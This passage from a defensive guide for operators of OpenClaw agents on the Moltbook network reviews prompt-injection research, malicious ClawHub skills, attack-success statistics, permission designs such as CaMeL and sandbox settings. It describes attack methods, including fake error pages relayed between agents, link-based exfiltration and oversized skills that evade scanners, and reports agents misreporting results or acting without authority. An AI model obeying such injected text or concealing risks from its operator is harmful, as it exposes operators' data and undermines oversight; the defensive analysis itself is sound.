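These percentages are the share of models that complied at least once, not the chance that a model complies with one request. Lupinacci and colleagues ran six versions of the attack up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded, so a model that complied once in 18 runs would count the same as one that complied every time. Their results for individual prompts are more informative. The most effective version from a document succeeded 77.8% of the time, and the most effective version from another agent succeeded every time.

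The researchers conclude that models trust other agents and drop their usual caution, but their design allows other explanations. Only one model refused the user in every run and then obeyed an agent, so there is little evidence for the contrast between users and agents. Three models show the same contrast between documents and agents. More importantly, the second agent's job was to carry out the first agent's instructions. It also received the bare command, without the shouting and pressure that may have given the attack away in the other tests.

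In a smaller test with three of the models, the researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that could only check a network connection. The user and the document could still get a command through it. The request from another agent failed because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and dropped the rest, which suggests that the models don't simply trust their peers. The attack through another agent worked again with a more flexible tool.

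*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) examines a different way for one agent to mislead another. The paper uses systems in which an orchestrator, which assigns tasks, sends one agent to read web pages and another to run code. A hostile page displays a fake error message saying that the content will open only if someone runs a file. The reading agent reports this as an obstacle. The orchestrator receives the report from an agent in its own system, rather than a demand from a stranger, and tells the coding agent to run the file.

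Averaged over models, this attack worked in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on how the system organised its agents. Ordinary injected instructions worked in 0% to 1%. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user directly asked it to, but systems built on it ran the code from the hostile page in 58% to 90% of trials. Rates for particular combinations ranged from 2% to 100%. The averages may also be too low, since the paper gives 58% for one configuration where the simple mean of the four models' rates is 76.5%.

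In several trials, the system ran the code even though one agent had noticed the danger. For example, a coding agent wrote a warning into the code but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the warning. This matters to an operator who has one agent read Moltbook and summarise it for a second agent with more powerful tools. The second agent never sees the stranger's post, but the request may still reach it through the first agent's summary, which looks more trustworthy.

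In both of these experiments, the agents belonged to one system. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, comes closer to a shared network because its agents represent different parties. Customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors in a simulated market, and the businesses' agents answer them. Some businesses advertise with false awards, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors or prompt injection.

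A business may not need any of these tricks, because all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. A fast answer was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better one. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit (the value of their purchases minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that asks for help on a shared network might likewise accept the first reply, which could come from a spammer's script. But choosing a restaurant is much less sensitive than sharing a key, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

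All of these models are old by late 2026. Triedman and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and the newest models in the Calabria study date from July 2025, so the percentages from these studies shouldn't go into an estimate for a current agent. The vulnerability to requests passed through a trusted intermediary is more likely to have persisted, because it depends on how people build these systems as well as on the model.

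### Resistance figures for current models

Developers now publish some figures of their own in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5. The results cover indirect prompt injection, in which the model encounters hostile text in material it reads during another task. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

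| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic helped design the test, and its models did better than other companies' on it, so that gap needs independent confirmation. The government institutes' involvement is some reassurance about the attacks themselves.

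*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, attacks sent directly in a chat rarely succeeded, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A post on a shared network arrives through a tool, so a low success rate for chat attacks is weak evidence that an agent will resist one.

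Attack success rates for the same model vary by setting. VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapted each attempt to the target succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment 7.03% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards cut this to 2.09%. Both rates are higher than the model's 0.5% on the general test. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface.

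Opus 5 did best as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. The article also cites OpenAI's December 2025 statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

These tests all measure responses to injection, not plain requests, and none has an agent reading a forum full of other agents. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 coding attacks, but it is also the model behind Doug and Mira, who listed and transferred files for people with no authority over them. A model can therefore resist disguised instructions and still comply too readily with open requests. An operator can use an injection score to compare models, but the score doesn't measure how likely an agent is to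 comply with a solicitation.

### How a low rate accumulates

Call the chance that an agent complies with one request p. It refuses that request with probability 1 − p. If every request is independent of the others and has the same chance of success, the agent refuses all of n requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it complies at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 300 requests, this gives:

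- p = 0.1%: 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%
- p = 0.5%: 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

At the 0.2% rate Opus 5 scored on single attempts, the chance of complying at least once in 300 requests would be 45%. At the rate of malicious posts 10a Labs reported, an agent that reads 15 posts every half hour would see 300 malicious posts in about four weeks, and one that reads 15 every four hours would take more than seven months. Reaching 300 requests would take longer, because some malicious posts don't ask for anything.

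Real requests are not independent, and published results show how this affects success rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts on an older model. The other rows below use the figures already mentioned and Opus 4.6's result after 200 attempts on a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, as measured | Formula's prediction |
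|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and the gap is large after 100 attempts or more, probably because an average rate mixes easy and hard cases. In a given situation, some attacks work on a model almost every time and others never work, and repeating an attack that never works adds nothing to the total.

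Suppose, as an extreme example, that one agent in ten has a 5% chance of complying with each request and the other nine never comply. The average rate is 0.5%, for which the formula gives a 78% chance of compliance over 300 requests. In fact, only about 10% of the agents will ever comply, but each of those almost certainly will, about 15 times on average. Variation of this kind makes it less likely that an agent will ever comply, but it concentrates the failures in a few agents. Twenty agents running on the same model with the same instructions will probably share weaknesses, so if one complies with a request in a post, several may well do the same.

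Copied posts have much the same effect. If an agent reads 300 copies of one message and refuses the first, it will probably refuse most of the others. For a campaign like the flood of greetings on 31 January, the number of different messages is a better value for n than the number of posts.

The formula assumes that p stays the same after each refusal, but an attacker can rewrite a message that fails. If the attacker learns from each failure, p rises with each attempt, and using the rate for the first attempt underestimates the risk. Zenity rewrote its message in its laboratory after its second post on Moltbook drew no votes or comments. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them discovered that a new private channel worked. Opus 4.8's rate of 7.03% against an adaptive attacker, compared with 0.5% on the general test, may partly reflect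 this kind of learning, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

An agent's history also affects p. Doug's warning made Mira more cautious, which lowers p for later requests. A successful request can raise p, particularly if it leaves a lasting change in the agent's memory. This makes further failures more likely but doesn't affect the chance of a first one.

The published figures may be too high or too low for an operator choosing a value for p. Much of the hostile text on Moltbook is crude spam, which probably works less often than specialists' test attacks. Plain requests, which the published tests don't cover, may work more often than injections. It makes sense to use separate values for different requests, since the same agent may guard a key carefully but readily forward an email. Where no measurement exists, trying several values reflects the uncertainty better than settling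 on one. If the result is acceptable at 0.1% but not at 1%, the operator doesn't yet know enough to rely on the agent's judgement.

Testing narrows the range slowly. If an agent refuses 300 varied test requests, the rule of thumb from the previous section puts p below about 1%. If p is 1%, the formula still gives a 95% chance of at least one failure over the next 300 requests. To bring that chance below 10%, p would have to be under about 0.035%, or one request in 2,850, and confirming this would take roughly 8,500 test requests without a failure. Few operators will run that many, so most will have to assume that the agent will eventually comply with some request and limit what it can do when that happens.

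## Setting the agent's permissions

An agent that complies with a stranger's request can do only what its permissions allow. The operator should set those permissions before the agent reads its first post, because an agent that has started reading may already have copied a key into its memory or a comment.

### Listing and cutting what the agent can reach

The operator starts with a list of everything the agent can read, change, spend or send. For OpenClaw the list is long. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, describe an assistant that can reach its machine's files, command line and browser, remembers its user's preferences and past conversations, and connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The operator then strikes out whatever the agent's role on the network doesn't need. If the agent only discusses things on a forum, little remains:

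| | A typical personal assistant | An agent that only joins forum discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Files, email, logged-in browser sessions, chat history, stored keys | Its instructions and the forum's posts |
| Change | Files, settings and anything else the command line can reach | Nothing, or a log of what it has posted |
| Spend | Payment tools, paid services, model usage | Model usage, up to a cap |
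| Send | Email, chat messages, web requests, posts | Posts and comments on one site |

Removing one permission does nothing if another gives the same access. Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" include a November 2025 case involving Antigravity, Google's coding tool. By default, its file reader could not open certain files, including one that held secret keys, but the model read that file through the command line. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends reviewing permissions together as well as individually.

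The guide also has a useful measure for the permissions an agent keeps, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious result the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. For an agent that can send email, the worst case is a message that has already been sent, while for one that can only draft email for a person to send, it is a bad draft. The drafting agent has still read whatever it used to write the email.

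The agent needs its own accounts and a machine identity, meaning credentials that identify the program rather than the person behind it. For a private operator, that means a separate user account on the computer (or better, a separate machine), a new email address and a separate key for the model provider. An agent that uses its operator's logins can do everything those logins permit, and nobody can tell from the logs which of the two acted. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover a single task. If a service offers only permanent keys, a separate key still lets the operator cut off the agent without disrupting anything else.

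Excessive access seems to be a common problem. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, identified 521 weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 developer reports about OpenClaw's security, and 35.3% of them concerned access. One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it was sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The researchers didn't confirm that attackers could exploit these weaknesses, and people who post about security may not be typical users. Least privilege was the most frequent advice in the Reddit comments, at 27% of 543 suggestions. One commenter recommended giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only propose code changes.

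The last step is to confirm that the agent no longer has the access the operator removed. OpenAI warns that a token may keep working until it expires, even after the operator has stopped the agent. The operator should log in under the agent's user account and try to open a private document, read a dummy key, send an email and reach a website that isn't on the list. Each attempt should fail. Asking the agent to try these things is a worse test, because the model may refuse to do something the permissions still allow. The operator should repeat the check after updates, since an update may give a read-only connection write access.

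### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Permissions that look reasonable one at a time can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a combination that lets attackers steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. An attacker's text can then get the agent to fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this. Outward communication includes more than messages, because a web address can carry stolen data when an agent opens it, loads an image from it or gives it to the user as a link.

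Willison usually recommends cutting outward communication, since that tends to reduce the agent's usefulness least. An agent can't follow this advice and still take part in a shared network, because reading the feed exposes it to untrusted content and posting is outward communication. The operator therefore has to remove its access to private data.

Partial limits on communication are also easy to get wrong. In July 2026 Willison reported an attack by Ayush Paul on Anthropic's chat assistant, Claude. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could open, but still let it follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose links let Claude spell out information one letter at a time, and used it to obtain the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that route.

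Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of damage than theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means having a lasting effect, such as deleting a file or placing an order. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent to be supervised by a person or subject to another reliable check. Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing instructions to forward the inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from real data (removing B), or have a person approve each message it drafts (limiting C).

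The two rules cover different harms that a stranger's message might cause:

| Harm | Does avoiding the trifecta prevent it? | Does the Rule of Two prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends private files to the stranger | Yes | Yes |
| The agent alters records in a company's system but can't send anything out | No | Yes |
| The agent deletes its own work or floods a forum with spam, with nothing private or sensitive in reach | No | No |
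| The agent gives its operator false information | No | No |

Willison at first welcomed the Rule of Two without reservation. He later added a correction to *New prompt injection papers*, objecting that Meta's diagram labels the combination of untrusted input and changing state as "safe". An agent can do harm with only those two properties, and every agent that posts has both. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover spam, misinformation or the agent's own mistakes, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. Operators should treat the rule as a minimum.

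Meta's rule applies "in one session", and Meta treats a new session, with an empty context, as a fresh start. But OpenClaw's long-term memory carries over between sessions. An agent could save a stranger's text to memory while visiting Moltbook, then load it the next morning while sorting email. Each session would seem to follow the rule, yet the stranger's text would have reached the private data. To prevent this, each session needs its own memory.

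The alternative to limiting an agent's access is to trust a filter or a well-trained model to recognise attacks. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them over 90% of the time.

Newer results are much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that screens what its coding agent reads and checks each action before the agent takes it. The testing company Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections, and none succeeded against three current Claude models with this system on. But Anthropic commissioned the test, the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model. Willison wants more independent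 confirmation and still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That approach seems right for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day.

### Separating reading from acting

Some operators want an agent to act on what it reads, such as by recording a bug in their software when someone on the forum mentions it. That agent would need access to both untrusted posts and the company's systems. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), describes six ways to build such systems so that text from outside can't trigger a harmful action. The most relevant here is the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Only a quarantined model with no tools reads the posts, and a separate privileged model uses the tools.

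The design works only if the quarantined model can't pass on free text. In the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, an honest summary was enough to carry an attack from the agent that read a page to the agent that ran code. The quarantined model should instead fill in fixed fields. For the bug example, these might be:

- the number of the post, which must match a real post
- the product concerned, from a list of five
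- whether the post reports a fault, yes or no
- how serious the fault is, from 1 to 3

Ordinary software checks the fields and discards anything that doesn't fit. A stranger can still trick the quarantined model into recording a fault that doesn't exist, but can't pass a command or web address to the privileged model. If a fresh copy of the quarantined model reads each post, one hostile post also can't affect how the system handles the others.

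A privileged model can't write a sensible reply if it is told only that post 4,121 reports a serious fault. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a workaround in which the quarantined model drafts the text and software stores it under a label. The privileged model, which never reads the draft, can then use the label to have the software post it. A stranger may influence the wording of the reply, but not where it goes or what else the agent does. The reply can't reveal a secret either, unless the operator gave that secret to the quarantined model.

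CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a check on where data came from. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain that the privileged model turns the operator's request into a short program before any untrusted text arrives. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before every tool call, CaMeL checks those labels against a policy and allows or blocks the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because of where its contents came from.

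CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, extends CaMeL by checking the whole program before any of it runs. It sorts data into four levels of trust, with the quarantined model's output at the bottom, and a value computed from several others takes the level of the least trusted. The operator can then write rules such as this one for payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

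"AG" means "at every step of every possible run", so the formula forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. If the program could break a rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model how, and the model tries to repair the program. One of the researchers' sample programs reads a channel's messages, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends him a message. A rule that recipients must be trusted would block that program before it read anything, because an attacker could have planted the address. The check is conservative, so it may also reject some safe programs.

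Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss how their designs make agents less useful but don't measure the effect. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents in simulated workplaces. A system without the defence completed 84%, so CaMeL completed about a twelfth fewer. The loss would probably be larger on a forum, because the AgentDojo tasks start from a clear request, while the next step in a conversation depends on what other people write.

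Willison points out that such designs help developers rather than people who assemble an agent from ready-made tools. An operator who can write a simple script can still get most of the benefit with two separate installations. One reads the network and writes the fixed fields to a file. The other reads only that file, after the script has checked it.

### When to ask a person

Human approval is the usual fallback when an agent needs more access than is safe. It works only if people read what they approve, and Anthropic's data on its coding tool, Claude Code, suggest that they often don't. Anthropic published the data to promote an automatic alternative, so it had an interest in making human review look unreliable.

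Users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual permission requests, but most of those commands are harmless. So Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. Even so, user approval fails too often to be the main protection. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands but still let about one in nine through.

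An agent that visits Moltbook every half hour and asks to post one comment each time would send its operator 48 requests a day. Most people would soon approve them out of habit. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single requests, so they may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, which could explain part of the difference. It makes sense to set fixed limits for routine comments and save approval for rare actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's examples of such actions are sending money, changing records and contacting customers. For an agent on a shared network, the operator could add private messages to new contacts and any increase in the agent's own permissions. The operator should completely block anything the agent should never do, such as revealing a key, because every request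 for approval is another chance to click "yes" by mistake.

OpenAI recommends showing the approver what an action will change and where any data will go, rather than just the name of a service. Before an agent comments on Moltbook, for example, the approver should see the full comment, a notice that anyone will be able to read it, and the post that prompted it, rather than just "Use Moltbook?" Software should build this display from the tool call itself, because an agent that has believed a stranger's false story may repeat it when asking for permission. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful approver can miss data hidden in invisible characters, so the software should remove those first. Since heartbeats continue while the operator sleeps, the software should refuse any request that isn't answered in time.

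### An agent that can only read and post

Suppose an operator wants an agent to discuss gardening on Moltbook and do nothing else. A suitable configuration would be:

- The agent runs on a separate virtual machine with none of the operator's files, logins or browser sessions.
- The model has three tools: one fetches the feed, one fetches a thread and one publishes a post or comment. It has no command line, browser or email.
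- A small program adds the Moltbook key to each request, so the key never enters the model's context.
- The machine can connect only to Moltbook and the model provider.
- The agent follows a saved copy of Moltbook's instructions that the operator has reviewed.
- Between visits, the agent remembers only the numbers of the posts it has answered.
- The program limits the number of posts per day and rejects any text that contains a link or something resembling a key.

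In Meta's terms, the agent has properties A and C but not B. It has no wallet to share and no command line for running commands. It also can't follow links, so it would not have appeared in Zenity's count of visitors. It can say that it agrees to join a group, but it can't take any other step to join.

The agent can still reveal whatever its instructions contain. A line saying that the gardening agent's operator lives in Leeds and will be away in August would be private data that a burglar could use. The operator should write the instructions as if they would appear on the site. Even if the instructions contain nothing private, claiming the agent on Moltbook links it to an X account, which may identify the operator.

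Strangers can also persuade the agent to post falsehoods, promote a cryptocurrency or repeat text that attacks other agents, and Moltbook's terms make the agent's operator responsible for what it posts. Bad advice can do serious damage if readers follow it. According to the tutorial site hackernoobtips (2026), an internal agent at Meta posted wrong advice on a company forum in March 2026 without human approval, and the advice set off events that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. An operator can reduce this risk by approving every post, which is manageable at two or three a day, or by reading the agent's posts each evening and deleting the bad ones.

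The operator shouldn't give that evening review to a personal assistant that has access to email and files. Strangers write the replies to the agent's posts, and an assistant that reads them is exposed to the same requests and could give away far more.

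## Handling requests to run commands or install skills

The gardening agent can't run a command for a stranger because it has no command line. An agent that writes code or adds new abilities needs some way to run programs, and strangers will ask it to run theirs. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs sorted the malicious posts it had found on Moltbook into 74 groups, which included instructions to run commands on the agent's machine and attempts to get agents to install untrusted skills.

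The shortest requests are a single line to paste into a terminal, such as the church's sign-up command that Tenable's researcher received. Other requests are for the agent to install a package (a bundle of software from a public collection) or save a skill file in its skills folder. A request in a setup guide is harder to spot, since the guide may be a useful tutorial with one step that downloads something.

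For most agents, one rule is enough: the agent may tell its operator about an offer but may not install or run anything a stranger supplies. The model will sometimes break that rule, so the operator also needs controls that still work when it does.

### Why reading the file first proves little

Many requests contain a one-line command that downloads a file and runs it in the same step. Whoever controls the server can change the file at any time, so an operator may open the address, find a harmless script and approve the command, which then downloads a different script a minute later. The server can also send one version to a web browser and another to a command-line program.

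Downloading the file once, reading that copy and running the same copy is safer. Even this fails if the script fetches more files as it runs, which installers often do. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious skills that sent Mac users to a public text-sharing site for the next step. The attackers could change what that page delivered at any time without changing the skill that a scanner had checked.

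A skill also lasts longer than a message. A stranger's comment normally drops out of the context when the session ends. But *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw loads its saved files, including skills, at the start of every session. A skill can contain scripts, which run on the machine without the model reading them. An agent may therefore act on a hostile skill in later sessions, even if it would refuse a hostile comment.

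Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills that ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, held in March 2026. They confirmed 445 whose main instruction file has instructions to download and run something in one step. Counting other risky steps too, such as installing with administrator rights, they estimate that 910 skills have such instructions in the main file, which the model reads every time it uses the skill, and only about 40 have them in a separate install script. A check of install scripts alone would therefore miss most of the problem. Ordinary software guides also use the download-and-run shortcut, so it doesn't by itself show that a skill is hostile, and many of the 445 probably come from honest authors.

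### Malicious skills on ClawHub

*ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), by the security vendor Koi, reports an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February. Koi judged 341 of them malicious and traced 335 of those to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

A typical ClawHavoc skill had professional-looking documentation that listed prerequisites, including a helper program the skill supposedly needed. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan, and Mac users got a script to paste into a terminal. The script installed an infostealer, a program that collects credentials and sends them to an attacker. It could take saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents, the keys people use to log in to other computers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency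 wallet.

Koi counted 111 skills disguised as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 28 as automatic updaters, along with 29 whose names copied or misspelled ClawHub's. Two skills outside the campaign hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code, where it ran during an ordinary search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file to an outside address.

Snyk, another security vendor, found a much lower share of malicious skills:

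| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update of 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |

Koi's share fell even though its count more than doubled, because the marketplace grew faster than the campaign. Snyk's figure is narrower because it covers only malicious content in a skill's written instructions that human reviewers confirmed. The highest count is from the security vendor Antiy, which attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to a single account, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). *SkillGate* (2026) puts this at roughly 20% of listed skills, but it would be 11% of the 10,700 that Koi counted in mid-February.

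All three companies sell security products, and none of the counts shows how many agents installed a malicious skill. ClawHub's download figures don't show this either, because the attackers inflated them. The attackers could also publish skills easily, since ClawHub required only a skill file and an account more than a week old. At least one fake trading skill was easy to find because it reached ClawHub's front page, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*.

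ClawHub responded by screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, and with a scanner called ClawScan. It now blocks downloads of skills that they flag as malicious. On 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would help with the screening. But Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, apparently because many scanners skip very large files. Another contained no malware but posed as a financial adviser. It fetched a list of products from its publisher's site each time it ran, so the publisher could change the agent's recommendations after installation. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

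*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a later independent study of the scanners, found that ClawHub had grown to 65,175 skills by June and that its three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 they had all checked. Two experienced reviewers then judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. Of the skills the reviewers considered worth flagging, the scanner based on a language model had caught 61%, VirusTotal 25%, and a tool that examines code without running it 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

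A clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Reviewers flagged a quarter of the "clean" skills they sampled, but these aren't necessarily malware, because the reviewers counted any definite concern about privacy, money or similar matters. The sample came from 276 skills that hadn't changed since March, so the rate may not hold for all clean skills. Other users' opinions rarely help, because 78% of listed skills had neither a star nor a comment.

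Koi recommends its own scanner, which is itself a skill that agents can install. By mid-February, Koi had also found malicious skills disguised as security scanners. A stranger's advice to install a protective skill therefore deserves the same treatment as any other install request.

### How OpenClaw performed in tests

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, gave 205 harmful instructions to OpenClaw and five products Chinese companies have built on it. They tested OpenClaw with two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, overall and for five of the study's 13 categories. "Scouting" means gathering information about a machine or network before an attack.

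| System | All tests | Scouting | Running malicious code | Stealing credentials | Sending data out | Spreading to other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | 19.4% | 71.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 85.7% | 0% | 28.6% | 20.0% | 8.3% |
| KimiClaw | 40.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| ArkClaw | 29.6% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
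| QClaw | 54.9% | 100% | 33.3% | 85.7% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| AutoClaw | 49.5% | 92.9% | 41.7% | 57.1% | 13.3% | 25.0% |
| MaxClaw | 16.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |

Many of the scouting tests used commands that administrators run every day, so the high scouting rates are less alarming than they look. The zero rates are also uncertain. OpenClaw ran none of the malicious code, but that category had only 12 tests, so the true rate could be as high as about 25%. The comparison between KimiClaw and OpenClaw on Kimi K2.5 is more informative. KimiClaw failed far more often with the same model, so the software around a model clearly affects how much harm the model does.

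These tests gave agents direct instructions, whereas a stranger on Moltbook has to reach the agent through a post. They also provide little evidence about what happens after a hostile skill is installed. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested this on a live OpenClaw agent connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the files on a Mac Mini. They first recorded how often the agent took harmful actions, such as issuing an improper refund or deleting data, without asking for confirmation. Then they installed skills with hidden hostile content and repeated the test.

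| Model | Harmful action without a hostile skill | With a hostile skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% |

The researchers installed the skills themselves, so the results don't measure how often an agent would accept one from a stranger. They show that a careful model offers limited protection once a hostile skill is installed. Adding a security skill, which made Sonnet 4.5 work through a checklist before acting, lowered the success rate of hostile skills only to 63.8%. Hidden scripts could do damage without the model considering the action at all.

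Both studies date from April 2026, so they tested OpenClaw before version 2.0 came out in August. Newer models may refuse more of these requests, but they still won't inspect scripts that run without passing through them.

### What a sandbox protects

A sandbox can be a container or a virtual machine. A container gives programs their own view of the files and network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in that kernel can let a hostile program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel. To escape it, an attacker needs a flaw in the software that separates it from the host, which usually exposes much less to attack. Docker, best known for containers, now offers small virtual machines for agents and says they support OpenClaw.

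For most operators, what they share with the sandbox matters more than which kind of sandbox they choose. If an operator connects the whole home folder to a container, a program inside can reach those files without escaping. The agent should get one folder that holds only the files for its task, preferably read-only. The operator should never give the agent access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker, because a program with that access can start a new container with the entire disk attached.

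Credentials often get into a sandbox by accident. Programs pass keys to each other in environment variables, settings that any command in the same session can usually read. Other keys are stored in configuration files and saved logins. Before connecting the agent, the operator should open a terminal inside the sandbox and look for anything worth stealing.

OpenClaw's built-in sandbox has these defaults:

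| Setting | Default | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Off | Commands run directly on the host |
| Type, once switched on | Docker container | The sandbox shares the host's kernel |
| Scope | One sandbox per agent | Files from one session remain for the agent's next session |
| Access to the agent's workspace | None | Commands in the sandbox can't see the agent's usual working folder |
| Network | None | Commands can't download or send anything |

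The first three come from OpenClaw's documentation as of July 2026. OpenClaw's *Configuration* confirms them for September and adds the workspace setting. The network default comes from an unofficial mirror of the documentation, so the operator should check it by trying to reach a website from inside.

Turning on the sandbox isn't always enough. Its mode can be "all" or "non-main", and "non-main" leaves the agent's main session on the host. OpenClaw's heartbeat runs in the main session, so an agent that visits Moltbook on its heartbeat would read strangers' posts outside the sandbox. The sample configuration in the documentation uses "non-main", so an operator who copies it could easily leave the main session exposed. The "elevated" tools setting also lets chosen commands run outside the sandbox even when it is on.

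OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls sandboxing "not a perfect security boundary". The Gateway, which manages the agent's connections, stays on the host, so an operator who wants to keep it and its keys away from personal files has to run all of OpenClaw on a separate machine.

### Limiting connections and commands

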